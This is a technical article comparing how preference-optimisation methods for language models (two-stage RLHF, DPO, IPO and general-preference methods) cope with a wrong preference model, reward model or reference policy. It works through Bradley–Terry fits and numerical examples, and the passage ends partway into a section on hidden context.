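# Robustness of preference optimisation to a wrong preference model, reward model or reference policy: PPO-type, DPO-type, IPO and general-preference methods compared

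## How preference data become a trained policy

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training that uses people's choices between pairs of responses to change how the model answers. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. How well a model predicts text is a poor guide to how well it answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it in half of its answers about it.

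Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model using the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and the general-preference methods drop the assumption that a single score per response explains people's choices. Each of these families of methods relies on some component being right, and a family is robust to an error in a component if it still reaches its target when that component is wrong. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a table that grades the families on three components: the model of how people choose, the reward model and the reference policy. Checking those grades requires knowing what each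 family computes.

### The data record

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It produces a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers write this probability π(y|x) and call π a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions, because the model selects a response as its action.

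In the notation of Xu and colleagues, one record of preference data has four parts, (X, Y⁽¹⁾, Y⁽²⁾, Z). X is a prompt. Y⁽¹⁾ and Y⁽²⁾ are two responses to it, drawn independently from a sampling policy, written μ below. A person reads both, and Z is 1 if that person prefers Y⁽¹⁾ and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains n such records, which the theory treats as independent. Each record therefore contains one bit of human judgement and doesn't show how much better the chosen response was or why.

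The bits depend on the preference function g\*(x, y, y′), the true probability that people prefer y to y′ for prompt x. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), who introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the randomness to which person is asked. Under this interpretation, g\* = 0.7 may mean that seven people in ten would always choose y and the other three never would. Swapping the two responses turns g\* into 1 − g\*, so g\* is one half when a response is compared with itself.

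*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is still the standard worked example of a real preference dataset. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all comparisons for a prompt in the same training step. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most of the responses came from supervised models and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the sampling policy was a mixture. In other datasets, the responses come from models unrelated to the one being trained.

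The sampling policy has a different role from the anchor policy, π_ref. A penalty measures how far training has moved the model from π_ref. Papers call both policies "the reference policy", and in the simplest set-up they are the same supervised model.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from single bits, most methods assume a form for g\*. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, under which every response has a scalar reward r\*(x, y) and only the difference between two rewards matters:

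$$g^*(x,y,y') = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer y to y′.

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of an article, and three candidate summaries A, B and C have rewards 1.386, 0.693 and 0, the natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1. The rewards of A and B differ by 0.693, so people prefer A to B with probability 2/3, or odds of two to one. They prefer B to C with the same odds. The rewards of A and C differ by 1.386, so people prefer A to C with probability 4/5, or odds of four to one.

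Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so the first two comparisons determine the third. A population that preferred A to C by only three to two would not fit the model. With nine responses, the model must account for 36 pairwise probabilities using only eight free reward differences. This restriction lets a method learn from sparse data, but real preferences may not satisfy it.

Adding the same amount to all three rewards changes none of the probabilities. More generally, two reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues call such functions equivalent. The DPO derivation depends on this equivalence.

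### Two-stage RLHF

The first stage fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score. Writing y_w for the response the person chose and y_l for the other one, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average, here over the dataset. This is maximum likelihood: the best r is the one under which the recorded choices are most probable. In the example, a record in which someone chose A over B adds 0.405 to the sum (minus the logarithm of 2/3), and a record with the opposite choice adds 1.099. If two thirds of people choose A, no other gap between the two rewards gives a lower average than 0.693. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note the general version: if the preference function does have the Bradley–Terry form, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset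 grows.

In practice the reward model is a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. For InstructGPT, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that such reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the researchers fixed the zero point by setting the average score of the human-written demonstrations to 0.

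In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the developer trains a policy to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself generates. The second is a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the anchor policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

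$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. The average is taken over the trained policy's own responses, so a policy that puts all its probability on a response with probability 0.001 under the anchor has a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9, while giving that response zero probability adds almost nothing. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response with zero probability under the anchor.

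Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

Generated text is a sequence of discrete choices, so a developer cannot differentiate the average reward through the sampled text in the ordinary way. Reinforcement learning instead draws responses from the current policy, scores each one as r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update and gives the whole family the names "PPO-based" and "PPO-type". One variant of InstructGPT added a term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict pretraining text,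 to recover performance lost on public benchmarks. The formula that follows omits this term.

### The policy that maximises the objective

The second-stage objective has an exact solution. Since each prompt can be treated separately, take one prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing out the average and the penalty together gives

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]
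=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that its denominator does not sum to one over all responses and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing by the sum repairs that:

$$Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the denominator by Z π\*(y) and separating the logarithm of Z leaves

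$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*. So the unique optimum is π\*, which is the anchor policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised.

Suppose the anchor gives the summaries A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so that the one people like least is the most probable. The optimal policy for several values of β is then as follows.

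| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anchor itself | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.245 | 0.102 | 1.08 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.39 | 1.60 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × 4, 0.3 × 2 and 0.5 × 1, and their sum Z is 1.9. The objective is 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64, which equals the natural logarithm of 1.9 to two decimal places, as the derivation requires. At β = 0.1, the anchor's higher probability for C has almost no influence.

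The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues lets π be any probability distribution. A neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent π\*, in which case training yields the best policy the network can represent, if the optimiser finds it. The formula also multiplies the anchor's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability however high its reward.

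Reinforcement learning is used even though the optimal policy is known in closed form, because the formula includes Z, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO makes the formula usable by reading it backwards. Taking logarithms of the optimum, with the prompt restored, gives

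$$\log\pi^*(y|x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)-\log Z(x),$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward function is thus expressible through the policy that is optimal for it. The intractable Z(x) is still present, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

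$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last two terms cancel because Z(x) is a sum over all responses, so for a given prompt it is the same for y and y′. Z(x) would remain if the preference model depended on the level of the rewards and not only on their difference.

What remains of the reward is the implicit reward of a policy π,

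$$\hat r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},$$

which is positive for responses that training has made more probable than they were under the anchor and negative for the rest. In the table's row for β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.744, 0.051 and −0.642. These are the original rewards 1.386, 0.693 and 0, each lowered by 0.642, the logarithm of Z. The differences are intact, and with them all the predicted choices.

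The last step puts the implicit reward into the loss that two-stage RLHF uses for its reward model, and treats the policy as the thing to fit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Written out, the difference inside the sigmoid is a single logarithm of four probabilities:

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y_w)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}.$$

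Computing the loss takes only the dataset and two language models, so training doesn't require sampling new responses. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response y_w relative to the rejected response y_l, with a weight of σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The weight is 0.88 when r̂ favours the rejected response by 2 and 0.12 when it favours the chosen response by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model's output degenerate.

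They also prove that the change of variables loses no generality. As long as β is positive and the anchor gives every response some probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that is the implicit reward of some policy. DPO therefore still has a reward model, which is now the same object as the policy, and it depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption as much as the two-stage method does. It also keeps the KL penalty, since β and the anchor are both part of the implicit reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that the two-stage objective and the DPO objective have exactly the same optimum when Bradley–Terry fits the preference data perfectly and the reward fit in the first stage is optimal.

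### Objectives without a reward

IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward with the preference probability. It maximises total preference minus τ times the KL divergence from the anchor, where τ has the same role as β. Total preference is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one drawn from the sampling policy. The target, like the data, therefore depends on the sampling policy, so *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the sampling policy and the anchor as separate inputs.

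General-preference methods fit a preference model that can represent choices no scalar reward explains, then optimise a policy against it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, fit a model that takes both responses as input and look for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each response by a vector instead of Bradley–Terry's single number, and use the resulting preference scores to train the policy.

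Two-stage RLHF has the most prominent record of use among these methods. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, name it as the basis for aligning GPT-4, Claude and other frontier models. This general attribution does not establish which method any laboratory used in a 2025 or 2026 training recipe.

### What each family needs

The families differ in how many models the developer has to fit. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish the class of reward functions that a given reward model can express from the class of policies that a given language model can express. Two-stage RLHF depends on both classes, while DPO depends only on the class of policies.

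- Two-stage RLHF needs comparisons, an anchor policy and a value of β. The developer fits a reward model under the Bradley–Terry assumption and then a policy, and must sample new responses from the policy throughout the second stage.
- DPO needs comparisons, a value of β and an anchor policy whose probabilities the developer can compute for every recorded response. The developer fits only the policy, again under the Bradley–Terry assumption.
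- IPO needs comparisons, a value of τ and an anchor policy with computable probabilities. The developer fits only the policy and assumes no form for the preference function. The recorded responses stand in for the sampling policy that the objective mentions.
- General-preference methods need comparisons or a ready-made preference model, an opponent for the policy to compete against, and an anchor policy if the objective includes a KL penalty. The developer fits the preference model, unless one is already available, and then the policy.

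## What misspecification and robustness mean here

Whether a method is robust depends on what has gone wrong and how one measures the result. Papers on preference optimisation use "misspecified" for several problems and "reference policy" for several objects, so a claim such as "DPO tolerates a wrong reward model" can be true on one reading and false on another.

### Four kinds of error

A class of models is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true model, so no amount of data can make the fit exact. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely. Before training, θ is 0, so all three are equally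 likely.

Suppose nearly every comparison in the dataset is between the first and third responses. People mostly prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, and the second response, which is the best of the three, becomes the least likely. At β = 1 the probabilities end up at about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because the policy class is too small to express the true rewards as implicit rewards.

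Estimation error comes from having too little data and shrinks as the data grow. If people prefer summary A to summary B with probability 2/3, the share favouring A in 100 comparisons is typically off by about five percentage points, and the share in 10,000 comparisons by about half a point. Shi and colleagues separate this error from misspecification by assuming unlimited data whenever they study classes that are too small. In a separate analysis, they construct a task in which every class is large enough but DPO still needs more comparisons than two-stage RLHF.

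Flipped labels are records that show the opposite of what the person preferred, perhaps because of a slip. If a random fraction η of the labels is wrong, the share of people who appear to prefer y to y′ is no longer g\* but

$$g_\eta = g^* + (1-2g^*)\,\eta.$$

*ROPO* (2024) derives the same expression for the probability that DPO fits to a given pair. If 80% of people prefer A to C and a fifth of the labels are wrong, A wins in 68% of the labels, and collecting more data only makes the 68% more certain. The two responses keep their order as long as η is below one half. A developer who knows η can correct for the noise with *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which changes the DPO loss so that on average it equals the loss on clean labels. Correcting for it is harder when η is unknown. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports an experiment that flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.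 Every method compared got worse as the rate rose, including those designed for noise.

A shift occurs when the trained policy gives responses unlike the ones people compared. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so a response with probability 0.001 under the sampling policy appears about twice. The reward model's score for it is little better than a guess, and an error there hardly affects the average loss. If the score is too high, reinforcement learning may make that response common. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe relying on the reward model to generalise to such responses as one of the two main approximations in two-stage RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues leave open how a DPO policy generalises outside its training distribution compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward.

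These problems overlap, because randomly flipped labels can push the data slightly off the Bradley–Terry model even when people's preferences follow it exactly. In the previous section's example, people prefer summary A to B and B to C by two to one, and A to C by four to one. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the data show 60%, 60% and 68%. The model would require 69% for the last pair, since 60% is odds of 1.5 to one, and 1.5 × 1.5 gives odds of 2.25 to one.

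Xu and colleagues use Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue dataset to test methods under a misspecified preference model, because earlier work suggests the dataset contains label noise that the Bradley–Terry model leaves out. Success on this dataset may show that a method tolerates noise, but it is weaker evidence that the method can handle preferences that no reward could explain.

### The roles of the reference policy

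Xu and colleagues use the single symbol π_ref for the source of the compared responses, the anchor of the KL penalty and the opponent in the total preference. Other papers separate these roles. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov) treats the policy that samples the data and the policy that normalises the log-likelihoods (the anchor) as distinct design choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses μ for the sampling distribution and π_ref for the anchor.

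We separate these roles because being wrong means something different in each. The source is a fact about how the dataset was produced, so a developer's model of it can be accurate or inaccurate. The anchor is a choice, since PPO and DPO measure the penalty from whatever model the developer supplies. That model is a mistake only if the developer meant to supply a different one or would have done better with a different one. The opponent is part of the goal, so replacing it changes which policy counts as best.

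If the compared responses came from other models, or from a mixture, the developer needs a substitute for their source. In practice this is usually a pretrained or supervised fine-tuned model, according to a footnote in slides by Xu and colleagues, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose half of the responses came from a model that gives a particular answer a probability of 0.02, and half from a model that gives it 0.0001. The answer's probability under the mixture is about 0.01, so a developer who takes the second model as the reference policy understates it by a factor of about 100. Xu and colleagues divide the supplied probability by the true one and measure the error as the root-mean-square distance of that ratio from 1. A developer can instead fine-tune a reference model on the recorded responses, which leaves only estimation error if the model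 can represent the mixture.

The two tests of a wrong reference policy show how the mismatch arises. For TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, the reference was an existing model fine-tuned on a filtered subset of the data. For IMDb film reviews, the error was deliberate: a fine-tuned model generated the responses, but the reference was the same model before fine-tuning.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same IMDb data but varies the quality of the anchor. The researchers added responses from an unrefined GPT-2-large model to the supervised fine-tuning data and left the preference data unchanged. DPO then reached a lower reward at a given KL divergence from the anchor. The added responses made the anchor a worse model to stay close to, rather than a bad estimate of the source, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a developer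 misjudges where the responses came from.

The source and anchor can also differ so much that the anchor would almost never generate the response people prefer. *P²-DPO* (2026) calls such responses off-policy and argues that DPO learns very little from them.

### Yardsticks

A method is robust only with respect to some measure of the trained policy. The literature uses four main ones, each averaged over prompts.

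| Yardstick | Definition | What it depends on besides people's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | average of r\*(x, y) for y drawn from π | nothing, but a true reward must exist |
| KL-regularised value | expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) | the anchor policy and β |
| Total preference | average of g\*(x, y, y′) for y from π and y′ from μ | the sampling policy |
| Distance from a Nash policy | the highest rate at which any policy beats π, minus ½ | nothing, if there is no KL penalty |

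Shi and colleagues judge methods by the KL-regularised value. Xu and colleagues use expected reward when the Bradley–Terry model holds and total preference when it doesn't. The Nash criterion is for populations whose preferences may be cyclic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that models such as Bradley–Terry rule out such cycles. Munos and colleagues also define a regularised version of the Nash criterion, whose objective again includes the reference policy.

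If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, expected reward, total preference and the Nash criterion all select the same policy, because the response with the highest reward is the most likely to be preferred over any given alternative. Otherwise, the three criteria can select different policies, and a method may be robust under one criterion but not another.

A wrong anchor shows the first kind of disagreement. In the three-summary example with β = 1, the intended anchor gives the summaries probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but the developer supplies one that gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With correct rewards, two-stage RLHF and DPO both arrive at 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07 instead of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The expected reward rises from 0.80 to 1.14 because the wrong anchor happens to favour the best summary, A, but the KL-regularised value, measured from the intended anchor, falls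 from 0.64 to 0.44. At β = 0.1, the policy gives A a probability above 0.998 with either anchor, so an error in the anchor has almost no effect on the expected reward.

Total preference and the Nash criterion can disagree when no reward explains people's choices. Suppose people prefer A to C with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.6 and B to A with probability 0.6. If the sampling policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, always answering A has a total preference of 0.67 and always answering B has 0.57. But B beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the Nash policy is to answer B. If the sampling probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, total preference is 0.55 for A and 0.57 for B, so B is best by both criteria. A mistake about the sampling policy can therefore change the target of a method that maximises total preference, but it does not change the Nash policy.

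Gölz and colleagues add a criterion that none of these captures, the average utility of a population whose members want different things. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities between 0 and 1, but the pooled choices need not follow any such model. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. It depends on b, which is how sharply users' choices respond to utility (they write β, but it isn't the KL weight). The Nash method has a distortion of about b/2, with or without a limit on the KL divergence. The distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about b without the limit, and can grow exponentially in b with it. At b = 10, the Nash method guarantees only about a fifth of the best achievable average utility, and RLHF and DPO guarantee less.

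### The published table

Xu and colleagues summarise the field in the following table. GPM refers to methods that use a general preference model. DRPO is their own method, doubly robust preference optimisation, which combines a preference model with a model of the source.

| Method | Robust to a wrong preference model | Robust to a wrong reward model | Robust to a wrong reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
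| PPO-type | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| DPO-type | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| IPO | ✓ | – | ✗ |
| GPM | ✗ | – | ✓ |
| DRPO | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The entries are claims to be tested. PPO-type methods tolerate only a wrong reference policy, and DPO-type methods tolerate only a wrong reward model. IPO tolerates a wrong preference model but not a wrong reference policy, while GPM tolerates a wrong reference policy but not a wrong preference model. A dash means the method has no reward model.

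A tick may mean that the method is consistent, so the policy approaches the best attainable one as the data grow, even though the component stays wrong. It may also mean that an upper bound has no term for the component's error. Xu and colleagues bound how far the expected reward of a trained policy can fall short of the best, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Their bound for PPO-type methods includes the reward model's error but not the reference policy's, and the reverse is true for DPO-type methods. The theorem doesn't cover IPO or GPM, whose entries appear to be based on which components the methods use.

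A missing term in a bound is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the bound's assumptions are reasonable. For PPO-type methods, the proof assumes coverage, meaning that no policy under consideration makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as π_ref does. If the compared responses came from an unsuitable source, that number may be so large that the bound is useless, even though it has no term for the reference policy.

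The tick for DPO under "reward model" needs even more care, because the proof assumes that the true reward is among the implicit rewards the policy class can express. This assumption fails in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues. DPO can still fit the rewards badly, even though it has no separate reward model that could be wrong.

Several ticks in a row don't mean that a method is robust to those errors in combination. DRPO has three ticks, but its guarantee requires either the preference model or the reference policy to be correct, so it doesn't cover the case in which both are wrong. The ticks also depend on how performance is measured. The bounds concern expected reward, and they become tight only as β shrinks. In the example with the wrong anchor at β = 1, two-stage RLHF lost about a third of its KL-regularised value despite its tick for the reference policy.

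A cross doesn't mean that the method fails on every dataset. For example, flipping a fifth of the labels breaks the Bradley–Terry model but leaves the order of A, B and C intact. DPO also converges to a definite policy when the model is false. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), it adjusts the anchor policy by the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. How good the resulting policy is depends on how people's choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

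## When human choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

Xu and colleagues mark PPO-type and DPO-type methods as not robust to a wrong preference model. Yet with plenty of data, a Bradley–Terry fit predictably ranks responses by how often they win against the other responses in the dataset, even when the model cannot describe people's choices. The top-ranked response can still lose to another by a clear majority. Changing which responses people compare can also change which response ranks first, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

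### What the model assumes

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry model from assumptions about annotators. It assumes that each response has a fixed reward that is the same for everybody, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each reward and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair, the share of annotators who pick y over y′ is the sigmoid of the reward difference.

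The Bradley–Terry model implies that preferences are transitive. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C, by a margin at least as large as either of the other two. It therefore rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that everyone shares the same rewards, so any disagreement about a pair is random. A population of two groups with opposite tastes violates this assumption, although its pooled choices may happen to fit the formula.

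The sigmoid is usually the mildest of Bradley–Terry's assumptions. If the biases follow a normal distribution, the cumulative normal curve replaces the sigmoid, which gives the Thurstone model. If 84% of people prefer A to B and 84% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry predicts that 96.5% prefer A to C, and the Thurstone model predicts 97.7%. Telling the two models apart would take roughly a thousand comparisons of A with C.

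A less obvious restriction is that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, not on what the responses have in common. Suppose people split evenly between an essay and a poem, and also between the poem and a copy of the essay with a misspelt title. Under the model, people would then also split evenly between the two essays, but nearly everybody would choose the one without the mistake.

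Xu and colleagues list transitivity, context-independence and perfect rationality among the Bradley–Terry model's unrealistic assumptions, and cite empirical studies that contradict these assumptions. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) cite observations of preference cycles in both human feedback and the judgements of language models used as annotators.

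An ordinary preference dataset can hardly reveal violations of the Bradley–Terry model. Under the model, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. Testing this requires comparisons of all three pairs, each repeated with many people, but Sun and colleagues point out that a typical response appears in only one comparison. The rankings used to train InstructGPT contain more comparisons per response, but a labeller who ranks nine responses cannot produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

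### Three responses that no scores fit

Another example has three new responses, A, B and C. From best to worst, 50% of people rank them A, B, C, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each person always chooses according to their ranking. Overall, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C.

The majority preferences contain no cycle, because A beats both B and C, but no Bradley–Terry rewards reproduce the numbers. The odds are 1.5 to one for A over B and nine to one for B over C, so under the model the odds for A over C would be 13.5 to one, or 93%, whereas the true figure is 60%.

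Maximum likelihood still returns the rewards that fit best, and these depend on which pairs are in the data. The table shows the result with unlimited data for two sampling policies. The first draws the three responses equally often, and the second draws A and B with probability 0.45 each and C with probability 0.10.

| | People's choices | Fit, equal sampling | Fit, sampling 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
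| A over B | 60% | 46% | 56% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% | 77% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Reward of A | – | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of B | – | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Reward of C | – | −1.03 | −1.23 |

With equal sampling, B scores about 0.15 higher than A, although 60% of people prefer A. With the other sampling policy, A scores about 0.25 higher than B.

The reason is that the fit matches expected wins. For one prompt, write μ for the sampling policy and set the derivative of the average loss with respect to the reward of a response y to zero. The result, for every y, is

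$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,g^*(y,y').$$

The right-hand side is the true rate at which y beats an opponent drawn from the sampling policy, and the left-hand side is the rate that the fitted rewards predict. Maximum likelihood makes the two equal for each response, even if the fitted rewards mispredict every individual pair.

In the example with equal sampling, if each pair is compared once, the expected number of wins is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for B, and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for C. The fitted probabilities give the same totals: 0.46 + 0.74 = 1.20 for A, 0.54 + 0.76 = 1.30 for B, and 0.26 + 0.24 = 0.50 for C.

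The equation also puts the rewards in the same order as the win rates, because its left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the win rates under the second sampling policy are 55.5% for A, 49.5% for B and 27.5% for C, so A ranks first.

B beats C by a wider margin than A does, and this advantage matters more when C is common. If A and B are equally likely to be sampled, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses. A developer could therefore change the top response from A to B by adding poor responses to the comparison set.

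### DPO and two-stage RLHF arrive at the same policy

DPO minimises the same loss as the first stage of two-stage RLHF. With an unrestricted policy class and an anchor that rules out no response, its implicit reward can match any reward differences, so the lowest loss and the rewards that achieve it are the same for both methods. This equivalence needs only the same data, the same anchor and β, and unrestricted classes in both methods, so it holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false.

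Suppose the anchor gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. If the pairs came from equal sampling, both methods produce a policy that answers B 81% of the time. If they came from the second sampling policy, both methods produce one that answers A 92% of the time.

How bad this is depends on the criterion. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by win rate, which is their total preference, so it gives the highest reward to the response with the highest total preference, whatever the preference function. IPO's objective favours the same response when its KL penalty is negligible. The cross in the table by Xu and colleagues is therefore too harsh for this idealised case if the criterion is total preference. Under the Nash criterion, equal sampling leads both PPO-type and DPO-type methods to the wrong answer, since A beats every alternative.

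The agreement with total preference has limits. When the KL penalty is substantial, the sizes of the reward gaps matter as well as the order of the rewards, and fitting the wrong preference model distorts those sizes. A policy class that is too small can also make the order wrong, as in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues.

The argument also assumes that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from one policy. Pásztor and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise, in which three equally large groups of people rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks A first and predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds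 prefer C to A. Leaving out a different pair puts a different response first, and including all three pairs in equal numbers gives all three responses the same reward.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what the fitted reward means when choices depend on something that is not an input to the reward model, which they call hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, or a passing error of judgement.

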